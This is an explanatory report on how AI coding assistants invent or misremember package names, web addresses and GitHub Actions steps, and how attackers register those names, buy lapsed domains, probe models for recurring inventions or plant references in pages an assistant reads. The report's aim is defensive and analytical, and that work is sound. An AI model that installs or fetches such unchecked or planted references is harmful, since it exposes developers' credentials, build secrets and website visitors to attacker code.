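# AI Assistants as a Source of Package Names, Links and Endpoints in Software Supply Chains

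## How a name in an AI answer becomes part of a software build

AI coding assistants use large language models to write, explain and change software. Much of what they write is references, which are names and addresses that tell software where to fetch or send something. An install command contains the name of a package, a configuration file contains the address of a server, and a set of instructions contains links to documentation. Some of these references are wrong. If nobody owns the name or address, anyone can register it, and software that uses the reference will then fetch the new owner's code or send the new owner its data.

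Security researchers treat this as a problem of the software supply chain, meaning the outside code, tools and services that go into a finished program. They use the term slopsquatting for registering package names that AI models tend to invent. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses the term phantom domain in *Phantom Squatting* (2026) for a domain that a model invents and that an attacker has registered or could register.

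### Dependencies, registries and install commands

Most programs rely on dependencies, which are outside code they need in order to work, such as libraries for reading dates or drawing charts. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so a project that lists ten packages may install several hundred. Most come from package registries, which are public indexes from which install commands fetch code by name. Python's registry is PyPI. The main one for JavaScript is npm, which is also the name of the program that installs from it.

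When a developer types `npm install` and a package name, npm sends the name to the registry, picks a version from the list it gets back, downloads it, and does the same for each of the package's dependencies. Nobody checks that the name belongs to the project the developer had in mind. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023), a proposal to change how Python installers treat names, describes this lookup as turning an "abstract" name into a "concrete" one. The developer supplies only a name, and the installer determines which registry's package it refers to.

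Names go to whoever registers them first. Under PyPI's *Name Retention* policy, a project that used a name elsewhere has no claim to it on the registry, even if that project becomes well known and the registered package does not. The maintainers remove malware, as well as empty packages that only hold a name, and they block some names in advance for security reasons. But PyPI gets 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), and the registry depends on outside researchers to scan packages and report the bad ones.

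Installing a package can also run its code. The manual for pip, Python's standard installer, states in *Secure installs* that a default install "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". A Python source package may include a script called `setup.py`, which runs automatically during installation or download, according to Cisco Talos' *The serpents tongue luring the python out of its den*. But a pre-built package, known as a wheel, runs no code during installation because the installer only unpacks the files and moves them into place, as *Use “pip install” safely* explains.

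JavaScript packages can declare scripts that run before or after installation, and for years npm ran them automatically. Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm runs a dependency's scripts only if the project has approved them. GitHub, which owns npm, describes the change in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). This removes the fastest route from a wrong name to running code, but not the main one. People install packages to use them, and a package's code runs with the program's full permissions as soon as the program loads it.

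### The parts of a web address

The host name in `https://hooks.builds.example.com/v1/events` reads from right to left. `com` is the top-level domain. `example.com` is the registrable domain, the part that someone can buy, often for a few dollars a year. Nobody can buy this one, because the internet's standards bodies have reserved it for documentation. `hooks.builds` is a subdomain, and the owner of `example.com` can create any number of subdomains without buying anything more. `/v1/events` is the path, and whoever runs the server decides what it returns.

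Whoever owns the registrable domain therefore controls where the link leads. If a model gets only the path wrong, the request still reaches the real company's server and usually returns an error page, as with about half of the dead URLs in Unit 42's sample. An invented subdomain of a real domain normally leads nowhere, and a stranger cannot buy it. However, anyone can buy an invented registrable domain, and encryption offers no protection because the new owner can obtain a valid certificate for it.

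Shared platforms are an exception. GitHub, where many projects keep their code, identifies each repository by an owner name and a repository name in the path, a pair called the repository slug. Anyone can register an owner name that nobody holds, so an outsider may be able to claim a wrong path on such a site, just as they might claim a wrong domain.

### Where a wrong reference comes from

A language model writes an answer by repeatedly producing a likely continuation of the text so far. Package names and web addresses follow strong conventions. An add-on's name usually combines the name of the tool it extends with a word for what it does, and documentation often sits under a subdomain such as `docs`. A name or address that fits these conventions is a likely continuation whether or not anything exists under it, and the assistant doesn't check unless it has a search tool and uses it. If nothing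 existed under the name or address when the model produced it, it is a hallucinated reference. The model also produces outdated references from memory, such as the old name of a renamed package or a domain that its owner has let lapse.

Other wrong references come from a document the assistant read while preparing the answer, such as an old manual or a forum post with a mistake in it. The assistant may copy the document perfectly and still give a wrong reference. Letting a model look things up is the usual remedy for hallucination, but in this case the lookup introduces the error.

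An attacker can also plant the reference by writing a web page, a package description or a file in a code repository so that an assistant that reads it will repeat a name or follow an instruction. In this case, the package or domain exists from the start because the attacker has prepared it.

These origins matter for the simplest defence, an existence check, which tests whether a name is registered or a domain resolves. The check catches a name that a model made up only until somebody registers it, and it does not catch planted names.

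### A worked example

The following case is hypothetical, as is the Unit 42 example that its last element comes from. In that example, a developer asks a pipeline assistant how to set up a deployment notification and receives a web address that could be fictitious, and that an attacker could have registered beforehand.

A developer asks an assistant for a build pipeline that reports when each build has finished. Such pipelines run on a continuous integration (CI) service, which starts a machine whenever the code changes and carries out the steps in the CI configuration, a file kept with the code. The assistant's answer contains a JavaScript package that formats the notifications, a line that downloads a setup script from a URL and runs it, and a webhook URL. A service automatically sends a message to a webhook URL when something happens. In GitHub's *About webhooks*, that message is an HTTP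 POST, a request that carries data, sent to whatever URL the user has configured. The developer installs the package, pastes in the rest and commits everything to the shared repository.

| Reference | When and where software first looks it up | What is in reach | What later builds get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package name | At the install command, on the developer's computer | The developer's files, keys and logins, and later the secrets of the build | The version in the lockfile |
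| Setup script URL | At the first build, on the CI machine | Source code, build secrets and the repository token | Whatever the server returns that day |
| Webhook URL | At the end of the first build, from the CI machine or the provider's servers | The message and any token it carries | Delivery to whoever owns the domain that day |

If no package exists under the name, npm stops with an error within seconds. If someone has registered it, the command succeeds and the output looks normal. The package's code then runs with the developer's permissions, either when the developer approves its install script or when the program first loads the package. On a typical work computer, that code can access cloud credentials and publishing tokens.

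An attack in early 2026 showed how much data code can steal when it runs during installation. According to PyPI, attackers used a leaked token to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package with 15 to 20 million installs a week. The malware ran on install, collected credentials and files, and sent them to a remote server. PyPI quarantined the release two and a half hours after its upload, after more than 119,000 downloads. The package name was genuine and not invented by an AI, so the case is evidence of what a bad install can reach, but not of how often a wrong name leads to one.

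The setup script is different because the developer may never have opened its URL. In that case, the first machine to open it is the CI machine, which often holds the keys for deploying the product. GitHub's guidance for its CI service, *Secure use*, warns that a single compromised action (a ready-made step that a pipeline borrows from another repository) would have access to all the secrets configured on the repository and might be able to write to it. It adds that one job can interfere with others, for example by leaving files in a shared directory that a later job processes. A script from an unknown server runs in the same environment. npm's new defaults don't affect the script because npm doesn't download it.

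The webhook runs no code in the build, but it discloses the name of the project, the commit, perhaps part of the log, and any access token that the developer put in the request so that the service would accept it. GitHub can sign its webhook messages, and GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads* describes the signature as a code computed from the message and a shared secret. The signature lets the receiver check the sender, but it does not protect a message sent to the wrong domain, because the domain's owner can ignore the signature and read the message anyway. A dead webhook is also easy to miss. Many teams prefer not to let a failed notification fail the build, and with that setup messages can go undelivered for months while every build passes.

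### How the references persist

After installing the package, npm writes a lockfile. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, this file records the exact set of packages so that colleagues, deployments and CI machines all install the same ones. Lockfiles protect against later tampering, but many installs lack that protection. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs at the time of the attack fetched whatever version was newest. PyPI also notes that a secure lockfile must contain hashes, which are short fingerprints of each file, as well as version numbers.

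However, a hash shows only that today's file matches the one from the first install. If the first install fetched an attacker's package, every machine that uses the lockfile will install that package until the registry removes it or somebody changes the entry. When a developer allows a package to run its install script, npm stores that approval in the project's `package.json` file, by default for that version of the package only, so colleagues also receive the approval with the code.

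No lockfile covers the two URLs. The machine looks up the domain again at later builds, so a reviewer's earlier check of the address doesn't establish who will own the domain then. An attacker who buys the domain months after the commit starts to receive requests, with no change to the repository for a reviewer to notice.

Developers reuse pipeline files that work, and companies turn them into templates, so one wrong address can end up in many projects, each with its own secrets. CI machines hosted by GitHub are temporary and start clean. A company's own machines are not guaranteed to, and GitHub warns that untrusted code can compromise them persistently. Deleting the wrong address from the pipeline file would not repair a compromised machine.

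### Typosquatting and dependency confusion

Attackers were exploiting wrong names long before AI assistants. In typosquatting, they register a misspelling of a popular package and wait for someone to mistype the name. PyPI lists typosquats among the usual forms of malware on the registry. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, asks all registries in its *Principles for Package Repository Security* to take steps against the practice, such as detecting names that are too similar to existing ones. This detection works because a typosquat has to look like its target, but a hallucinated name need not look like any existing package. It may join two ordinary technical words that nobody has joined before.

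In dependency confusion, the name is right but the installer fetches the package from the wrong place. Stufft gives the example of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Its developers kept an internal package called `torchtriton` in their own registry, which they had designed for use alongside PyPI, but they had not claimed the name on PyPI. An attacker claimed it and published a malicious version. By default, Python installers combine the packages from all the registries a user has configured, so they could pick the attacker's copy. Users can prevent this by telling the installer which registry to use for each package, but a hallucinated name has no correct registry.

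Attackers also find hallucinated names differently. Typosquatters guess which typing mistakes people will make, and dependency confusion requires knowing the names a company uses internally. To find hallucinated names, an attacker can ask the public models that developers use the same kinds of questions developers ask, and note which invented names recur. Unit 42 describes this procedure for web domains and calls it adversarial hallucination probing.

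### When an agent runs the command

In the worked example, a person typed the install command and had a chance to question the package name. A coding agent is an AI system that can run commands, edit files and fetch web pages as well as suggest code. It can go from the request to the installed package without giving a person that chance.

Some existing safeguards rely on a person being present. The command `npx` fetches a JavaScript package by name and runs it. According to npm's documentation, it first asks for confirmation if the package is not already in the project, to guard against mistyped names. But it proceeds without confirmation when it detects a CI environment or finds no interactive terminal, as happens when an agent passes its commands through another program instead of a terminal. Blocking install scripts makes little difference, because `npx` runs the package itself anyway.

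Many agents ask the user before running a command, but there is reason to doubt that users read these requests closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. In a study that an outside firm ran for Anthropic, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. They caught it 13.6% of the time overall, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

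Anthropic was making the case for its own automated check, which it has since made the default for many users. Even so, people would probably do worse than the human figure at catching wrong package names. The testers faced obviously dangerous commands, while an install command with a plausible but wrong name looks like the harmless ones a developer has been approving all day. The 89% may not apply to package names either, because the check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and installing a package does not ordinarily look like any of these.

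## Package names that do not exist: the first large study and its 2026 repeat

The risk from wrong install commands depends on how often models write them. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024), by the security researcher Bar Lanyado, describes two early estimates. For the first, in 2023, Lanyado asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, 457 programming questions. For almost 30% of them, the model recommended at least one package that did not exist and whose name an attacker could have used.

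For the second, he asked four models 47,803 "how to" questions covering five programming languages, with a standard prompt that told each model to admit when it did not know the answer. He reports hallucination rates of 22.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 24.2% for GPT-4, 29.1% for Cohere's Coral and 64.5% for Google's Gemini Pro. He does not define these rates, so it is unclear whether they are percentages of answers or of package names.

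Some of the invented names were useless to an attacker. Go has no central registry and loads packages from addresses such as GitHub repositories. Many of the invented addresses were under a user name or domain that somebody already held. The .NET registry reserves prefixes such as `Microsoft`, so outsiders cannot publish under them. Even so, 215 invented names appeared in the answers of all four models.

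### The huggingface-cli package

The models repeatedly gave `huggingface-cli` as a package name. It is the name of a command-line tool from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the tool comes in a package called `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the missing name, and a second dummy package under a meaningless name to see how many downloads come from automated scanners.

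He reports that the first package had more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months. The education company DeepLearning.AI gave a figure of more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024 in *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, and said their cause was unclear.

Download counts include file requests from both people and build machines, and one project that reinstalls its packages at every build can account for hundreds of downloads. Downloads of the meaningless name give an estimate of scanner traffic, but nobody would type that name by accident. Many people might type `pip install huggingface-cli` without asking an AI, because they know the command and assume that the package has the same name. A fairer control would have been the command name of another popular tool that no model recommends as a package.

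People also download packages by following written instructions. Lanyado found the wrong install command in a research repository from the Chinese company Alibaba, which a press report in the AI Incident Database identifies as GraphTranslator. Anyone who followed those instructions got the name from Alibaba, and the instructions don't show whether an AI wrote the command. The experiment is good evidence that a plausible but previously unused package name can attract thousands of installs, but it doesn't show how many of them began with a model's answer.

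### 576,000 code samples from 16 models

In the first large study, *We Have a Package for You!* (June 2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues tested three commercial models from OpenAI and 13 open models, which anyone can download and run, such as CodeLlama, DeepSeek and Mistral. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. By then, the same researchers had already described the models as dated in a summary, *Package Hallucinations* (2025). The rates they measured are now out of date, but later work still uses the study's design and prompts.

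About half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For the rest, the team had a language model turn descriptions of popular packages into coding tasks. Fourteen models each answered 19,200 Python prompts and 19,200 JavaScript prompts, and two Python-only models answered the Python prompts, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

It is hard to tell from code which packages it needs, because code refers to modules, and a module may have a different name from the package that contains it. The team therefore collected package names in three ways. They read the install commands in the answers, which appeared in 7% of the output. They gave each code sample back to the model that had written it and asked which packages it required. They also gave the model the original question again and asked which packages would help. They counted any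 name missing from the registry's list of January 10, 2024 as a hallucination.

The models produced 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript, and the smallest CodeLlama had the highest, 26.1% and 35.7%. The rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were four to six times lower than Lanyado's, probably more because of the questions and the unit of counting than because of the models.

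Spracklen and colleagues call their rates a lower bound, because somebody may have registered some of the invented names before January 2024. But the rates could also be too high. If a model lists a module from a language's standard library, which nobody has to install, among the packages to install, a plain comparison with the registry can count it as invented. The 2024 study describes no correction for this. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), correcting for standard-library names lowered the average Python rate across eight small open models from 32.3% to 24.7%.

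Repetition matters more to an attacker than the average rate, because registering a name that a model invents only once is unlikely to be useful. The team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each of them ten more times on four of the models. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. An attacker can therefore distinguish stable names from accidental ones by repeating a prompt a few times. The stable names also suggest that hallucinations do not come from unlucky random choices by the model. Restricting the models to more probable words did not lower the hallucination rate.

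Few of the names looked like typing errors. Of the invented Python names, 13.4% were within two character changes of a real package, while almost half were six or more changes away. Only 0.17% had belonged to packages since removed from PyPI, so old training data explains little. About 9% were real JavaScript packages that the model had offered for Python. The models mostly invented different names, with 81% of names appearing in the output of only one of the 16 models.

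### The same prompts in April 2026

Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models between April 22 and 28, 2026, and collected 199,840 answers for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. The models had no search tools and ran mostly on default settings, though GPT-5.4-mini ran at minimal reasoning effort to save money. The paper's fourth version, in November, replaced all the figures from earlier versions.

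Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements, then looked up each one in the live registries on November 7 and 8, using two methods per registry. A name counted as absent only if neither method found it on either day. If the package existed, Churilov checked its creation date and treated the name as a hallucination only if the package was created after the model answered.

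The paper gives two rates. The first is the share of package mentions that use an invented name, which the 2024 study also measured. The second is the share of answers, which the paper calls generations, that contain at least one invented name.

| Model | Invented, share of mentions | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Answers with an invented name | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
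| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini is worst on the first rate and best on the second because of its refusals, shown in the last column. Churilov counts any answer without usable code as a refusal, and a refusal cannot contain a wrong package name. If refusals were excluded, about 3.1% of GPT-5.4-mini's answers would contain a wrong name, and Claude Haiku 4.5 would have the lowest share, at about 2.4%.

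Churilov concludes that these models are at the level of the best commercial models of 2024. The comparison is inexact because the 2024 benchmark of 3.59% is GPT-4 Turbo's rate for Python alone, while the 2026 rates combine Python and JavaScript. When each language is compared separately, all five newer models did worse than GPT-4 Turbo in Python and better in JavaScript.

The two studies also collected package names differently. Spracklen's team asked the models for lists of packages and got more than three names per code sample from GPT-4 Turbo. Churilov took only the names that appeared in the models' answers, on average fewer than one per answer. A model that has to fill a list may guess more. The safest reading is that the rate of nonexistent names for leading models was still a few percent in spring 2026, and that these two studies don't show whether it had risen or fallen.

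In 2024 JavaScript had the higher rate of nonexistent package names, but in the 2026 repeat Python had the higher rate for every model. Churilov suggests that Python's naming habits are less regular, which gives a model more ways to form a plausible wrong name. But part of the gap may come from the counting, because a Python package's import name often differs from its package name, and the study could correct only for the common cases.

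The paper also reports that the gap between open and commercial models has disappeared. That finding rests on a single open model, DeepSeek V3.2, which is far too large for most people to run on their own computers. Small open models still do badly. In the August 2026 test of eight such models, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters produced 100,896 package names, of which 48,330 did not exist.

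All five models invented more names for the tasks written by a language model (about 5% of mentions) than for the Stack Overflow questions (2 to 3%). Churilov treats the lower figure as a minimum for everyday use. It could also be the more realistic one, because the model-written tasks derive from package descriptions and so nearly always call for an outside package. But the prompts have been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them, which would lower the measured rates.

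### Why the earlier figures were withdrawn

The first three versions of the paper gave rates of 4.62 to 6.10% and a set of 127 names that all five models invented. *Slopsquatting Is Not Over* (2026), a July news item from the security company Secure.com, led with the 127 names, and the abstract of a talk at an OpenSSF conference in October repeated the rates. Churilov withdrew them in November, and the corrected rates are about a fifth lower for every model.

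The largest correction concerns import names, which can differ from package names. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) gives the example of Pillow, a Python image library that developers install with `pip install Pillow` but import with `import PIL`. A program that treats the import name as a package name will report correct code as a hallucination if no package has that name. Raj and Sahu built a detector for invented names, and most of its mistakes came from such mismatches.

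Churilov's new rule uses a published table that matches about 1,157 common import names to packages. If a name appears only in import statements and the table matches it to a real package, it no longer counts as nonexistent. A name that a model put in an install command still counts, even if it is a valid import name, because the installer looks up that exact name.

The second fault was the list of existing packages. Earlier versions used the lists from the 2024 study's data, which were older than the new answers, so packages published in the meantime looked invented. Other entries were names that no registry would accept, for example because they contained spaces.

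The number of invented mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Import names account for 189 of the difference, packages that already existed for 51, and impossible names for 44. The remaining 12 were one spelling variant and names that the checks could not settle.

Churilov also could not reproduce the set of 127 names. The stored data gave 139 names, 121 for PyPI and 18 for npm. Of the PyPI names, 26 came only from correct import statements, and a few more belonged to existing packages or remained unclear. That left 88 PyPI names and 16 npm names, or 104 in all.

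### Names that all five models invent

These 104 names are under 5% of the 2,282 different names that the five models invented. But the models repeated them so often that they make up 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who can register only a few packages would start with these names, because one package could reach users of several companies' models.

Churilov proposes two explanations. The first is that companies train their models on much the same public text, so if tutorials refer to a package by an informal name, all the models learn that name. The second is that models extend naming conventions too far. For example, JavaScript code for the Ember framework imports modules with names such as `@ember/service`, and the models' output includes instructions to install these modules as separate packages, although Ember ships them only inside its main package.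 Either way, fixing one company's model would not remove the name from the others.

Two models typically shared about a fifth of the names that either invented. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared a third, but the study's data cannot show whether this comes from common training data or similar ways of inventing names.

Attackers can register only some of the 104 names. The Ember names are in an npm scope, a prefix under which only the organization that owns it can publish. The security company Socket reviewed the npm names in spring 2026 and judged 12 of them open to outsiders. PyPI's security team reported that 41 names on the earlier, longer list were open. Together these make up the 53 available names that circulated alongside the figure of 127. The PyPI part of the list has since shrunk, and Churilov gives no new total.

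Of the 104 names, 54 are one character away from a registered package, and 81 are within two. Registries that screen for names too close to existing ones could catch many of these, but PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm 4.2 million, so almost any short name is close to an existing one. A filter that blocked every name within two characters of a registered package would also block a great many legitimate projects.

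### How often somebody registers an invented name

Churilov sent the list of shared names to PyPI and Socket on April 29, 2026, to give them time before publication. The next day the list went into the project's public repository by mistake. It stayed there until November 7, and one third-party copy is still public.

The mistake made it possible to test whether publishing invented names helps attackers. If it does, people should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones. Churilov wrote down the method before checking any registry, though only the author's own records show when. The main comparison group was the 128 names that four of the five models had invented. Within matching bands of name length and frequency, people had registered none of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones. The 95% interval for the effect of publication on the registration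 rate runs from a decrease of 6.9 percentage points to an increase of 2.5.

There is no visible effect, but the test was weak. With groups of this size, it had a good chance of detecting only a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. The comparison depends on two registrations, and one or two more in the other group would have changed the result. Few people may have seen the list. The archived copy had 20 downloads, and an attacker had to know that the file existed. The result therefore does not show that publishing such names is safe, and a widely publicized list might have a different effect.

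The overall count is more informative, since 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had an owner about six months later. Churilov checked the registries' records but did not inspect most of the packages. One of the 25 had carried malware, and npm had already replaced it with a placeholder. Two were empty. The publisher of one said it was there to reserve the name, and the other used a name printed in an earlier version of the paper. The remaining 22 contain files of unknown purpose. They may include attacks, ordinary projects whose developers happened to choose the name, and packages that researchers registered to keep attackers out.

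At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, had hosted malware before the experiment, which the registries removed. Churilov calls such names natural targets because the models still suggest them after the malware is gone. This seems too strong for the 13 npm names, since npm holds them with its own placeholders and nobody else can publish under them. It is unclear whether the 10 PyPI names are available. Past malware under a name also doesn't show that the attacker was targeting AI users. Criminals imitated popular packages long before these models existed, and a model may have picked up the name from those campaigns. Later cases, in which attackers built packages for AI assistants to choose, are better evidence of intent.

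### The size of the threat

Between 2 and 3.4% of answers contained an invented name, and about 1% of such names had an owner six months later. If the registered names were as common as the rest, roughly two to four answers in 10,000 would have pointed to a package that somebody registered after the model invented its name. Only one of the 2,282 names is known to have carried malware after the models invented it, so about one answer in 100,000 would have pointed to known malware. That rate is uncertain because it rests on a single case, and it would be higher if any of the 22 uninspected packages contained malware.

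Even that small share of answers could affect many people. Spracklen and colleagues note that a rate of a fraction of a percent would still produce tens of thousands of invented packages, given tens of millions of code completions a day. The average also holds only if attackers choose names at random, which they have no reason to do. Testing all five models cost about $1,160, and registering a package is free. One person could change the estimate within a day by registering the most frequent names. Registered names can also cause errors in training methods that use the registry to tell real names from invented ones.

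However, a wrong name in an answer does not by itself install a package. Churilov's rates include import statements, which do not download anything. If the package is missing, the program stops with an error, and the developer or agent must decide what to install. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) make the same point about Rust, a systems programming language, in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*. An invented package in Rust source code does not trigger a download until somebody adds it to a separate dependency file.

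Real requests may also differ from test prompts. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) gave prompts from real chatbot conversations to five models newer than those in the original chats. The answers used 403 different Python modules, of which 47 (12%) did not exist. Most of these were one-off mistakes, so their share of all mentions would be lower. Raj and Sahu wrote 300 prompts of rising difficulty for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Their detector never gave up on the model's answers to routine data-engineering tasks, but it gave up 73% of the time on prompts designed to draw out invented names.

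Package registries could supply the missing number, which is how often people and agents try to install packages that do not exist. When an installer requests a missing package, the registry returns a 404 error and can log the name. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), the word slopsquatting came out of a conversation about these logs in April 2025. The logs would show which invented names were most valuable to an attacker, and so which ones a registry should block first. Because people also mistype and guess names, the logs could not be used to tell which requests began with an AI.

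Published measurements also lag behind model releases. Zheng and colleagues' paper appeared in June 2026 but tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Opus and several open models. It found similar rates across all of them, unlike the earlier work on Python and JavaScript. The August studies used small or older models. No published measurement of invented package names appears to cover a model released after March 2026, with one possible exception. During Churilov's run, some responses from DeepSeek's service identified the model as a later version, V4 Flash, so some of the answers listed under V3.2 may have come from V4 Flash.

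## What generated source code and CI files point to

Package names are only one kind of reference in AI-written code. Web pages load scripts from URLs, programs send requests to outside services, and builds reuse steps from other people's repositories. Li and Gao (2025) measured all of these in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* and listed eleven ways they can go wrong.

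The experiments used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and a small Llama 3.1 model that the search company Perplexity had adapted. Given these models, the experiments probably date from the second half of 2024. All four models were small or cheap even then, and developers have since moved to much stronger ones. The rates below should therefore not be applied to current assistants, although the ways of taking over a reference still work.

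### The questions and the checks

Li and Gao gave the models 104,782 coding questions from Stack Overflow, each in four forms: the plain question, and versions asking for a code example, for one package with a code example, and for five packages. They also turned 20,010 questions about continuous integration (CI) into requests for a complete configuration file for GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. This made 439,138 prompts in total.

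The researchers' tool, SSCGuard, altered many of the questions. It turned each question about Java into five new ones by replacing Java with Node.js, Python, PHP, Ruby or Perl. It also replaced the names of other CI services with GitHub Actions. A question about a feature of Jenkins, another CI service, may have no answer in GitHub Actions, and a model that must still produce a complete file may invent a step.

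SSCGuard then pulled the references out of the answers and looked them up.

| Threat | How the tool detected it | Rate, lowest to highest model | Who could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented package | The registry has no such name | 33.01–52.77% | Anyone who publishes the name |
| Invented or lapsed domain | The request fails and the domain is for sale | 1.67–3.35% | Anyone who buys the domain |
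| Invented GitHub account | The repository is missing and the account name is free | 5.83–18.04% | Anyone who opens the account |
| Invented build step | GitHub has no such repository | 70.29–95.95% | Anyone, if the account name is free |
| Invented version of a build step | No tag or branch has that name | 2.22–9.12% | The project's maintainers |
| Ambiguous version of a build step | A tag and a branch share the name | Fewer than 20 cases | The project's maintainers |
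| Library version with a known flaw | It matches a list covering 64 JavaScript libraries | 4.58–6.97% | Anyone who knows the flaw |
| CI file open to code injection | A code analysis tool flags the file | 0.10–2.18% | Often anyone who can open a pull request |
| Missing file on a live server | The URL returns a 404 error | 13.33–23.27% | Normally only the server's owner |
| Abandoned package | The registry marks it as deprecated | 2.59–4.69% | Its owner, or anyone who knows an unfixed flaw |
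| Build step at an old address | GitHub redirects the request | 0.37–0.64% | Anyone, if the old account name is free |

The package rates are far above those in the studies of package names, largely because half of the coding prompts required packages. GPT-4o-mini's rate for Python was 8.36% on the plain questions and 37.09% when the prompt asked for one package. Another reason is that PHP package names have two parts, and the models often gave only one. Li and Gao's defence, which asks the model to confirm that each package exists, covers only packages.

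### Scripts that a web page loads

A web page can load a JavaScript library from a URL, without an install command. Each visitor's browser fetches the script and runs it as part of the page. Whoever controls that URL can read what visitors type, including passwords, and act inside their logged-in sessions, even if the developer's computer is never at risk.

Some of the domains for sale had once been correct. For example, GPT-4o-mini referred to the former domain of an image-editing library whose npm package still had 433 downloads a week. The owner had let the domain lapse, so anyone who bought it would also receive requests from older websites that still point to it.

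It is unclear which prompts the average domain rates cover. The paper's method section describes collecting URLs only from answers to the plain questions and the requests for code examples, but the results also include a domain rate for the single-package prompts. On those prompts, the rate for Meta's own Llama model was 4.58%, up from 0.32% on the plain questions.

An attacker can sometimes take over a link without owning its domain. Content delivery networks such as UNPKG serve files directly from npm packages and include the package name in the URL. If a model invents the package name, the URL still passes any check of the domain alone, because the domain is genuine. An attacker can then publish an npm package under that name and serve files through the network's trusted address. Li and Gao found between 24 and 200 such invented names per model.

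Missing files on live servers were much more common, but they mostly just break the page.

### Old versions

A reference can name the right library but give the wrong version. An attacker can then look for websites that run a library with a published flaw, without having to take over anything. For example, GPT-4o-mini recommended version 0.21.1 of axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests. That version has a high-severity vulnerability. The rates of 4.58 to 6.97% come from a list of 64 libraries and don't count flaws in any others. The paper's text also gives 13.33 to 23.27% for outdated versions, but these figures are identical to those for missing files and look like a mistake.

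Abandoned packages still belong to their owners, and the danger is that nobody will fix new flaws in them. The models also recommended npm packages that their owners had deleted. Li and Gao point out that an owner could publish quite different code under the old name.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compared dependency changes made by coding agents and by people in public repositories. Agents chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.5% of the time, and people 1.6%. A patched version usually existed already. Fixing the vulnerable choices required moving to a new major version, which can break existing code, in 36.8% of cases for agents and 12.9% for people. These results are consistent with models recalling version numbers from old training data.

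### Repositories whose owner name is free

If the owner name in a repository link is unregistered, an attacker can register it, create the matching repository, and control whatever the software fetches from it, which may be a script that runs immediately. Registering one account can give the attacker control of several wrong links. Meta's Llama model, for example, generated references to six repositories under a single account that did not exist.

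Renamed accounts create a less visible risk. When an owner changes an account name, GitHub redirects old links to the new address, but anyone can then register the old name. If someone does so and recreates the repository, the redirect breaks and every old link leads to their repository instead. A model may reproduce the old address from its training data. The link works normally until the takeover, so neither checking that it exists nor testing the software reveals a problem.

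Li and Gao found few redirected build steps, and all the old account names still had owners, so nobody could have hijacked those steps then. GitHub also permanently blocks reuse of some heavily used owner-and-repository pairs after a rename. But CraftedSignal (2026) describes a study of agent skills, the instruction files that agents load for particular tasks, in which 121 skills depended on seven repositories open to this kind of takeover.

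On average, the four models shared under 1% of their invented accounts and domains, so an attacker would have to register many names to reach users of all four. This may no longer hold, since the newer models Churilov tested shared far more of their invented package names. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that newer models still invented the owner for 92% of recent trending repositories.

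### A build step from a stranger

The highest rates in the study are for build steps, which GitHub calls actions. A CI file uses an action by naming the repository that contains it. The following file builds and publishes a website whenever the code changes. Angle brackets mark the names an assistant would fill in.

```yaml
on: push
jobs:
  publish:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v4
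      - run: npm ci && npm run build
      - uses: <owner>/<upload-action>@v2
        with:
          token: ${{ secrets.DEPLOY_TOKEN }}
```

The `on` line sets the trigger, and each job runs on a fresh virtual machine, as *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) explains. A `run` line is an ordinary command, and a `uses` line fetches an action. The first action here is GitHub's own and copies the project's code onto the machine. The last comes from a third party and uploads the finished site, using a secret token that the file passes to it.

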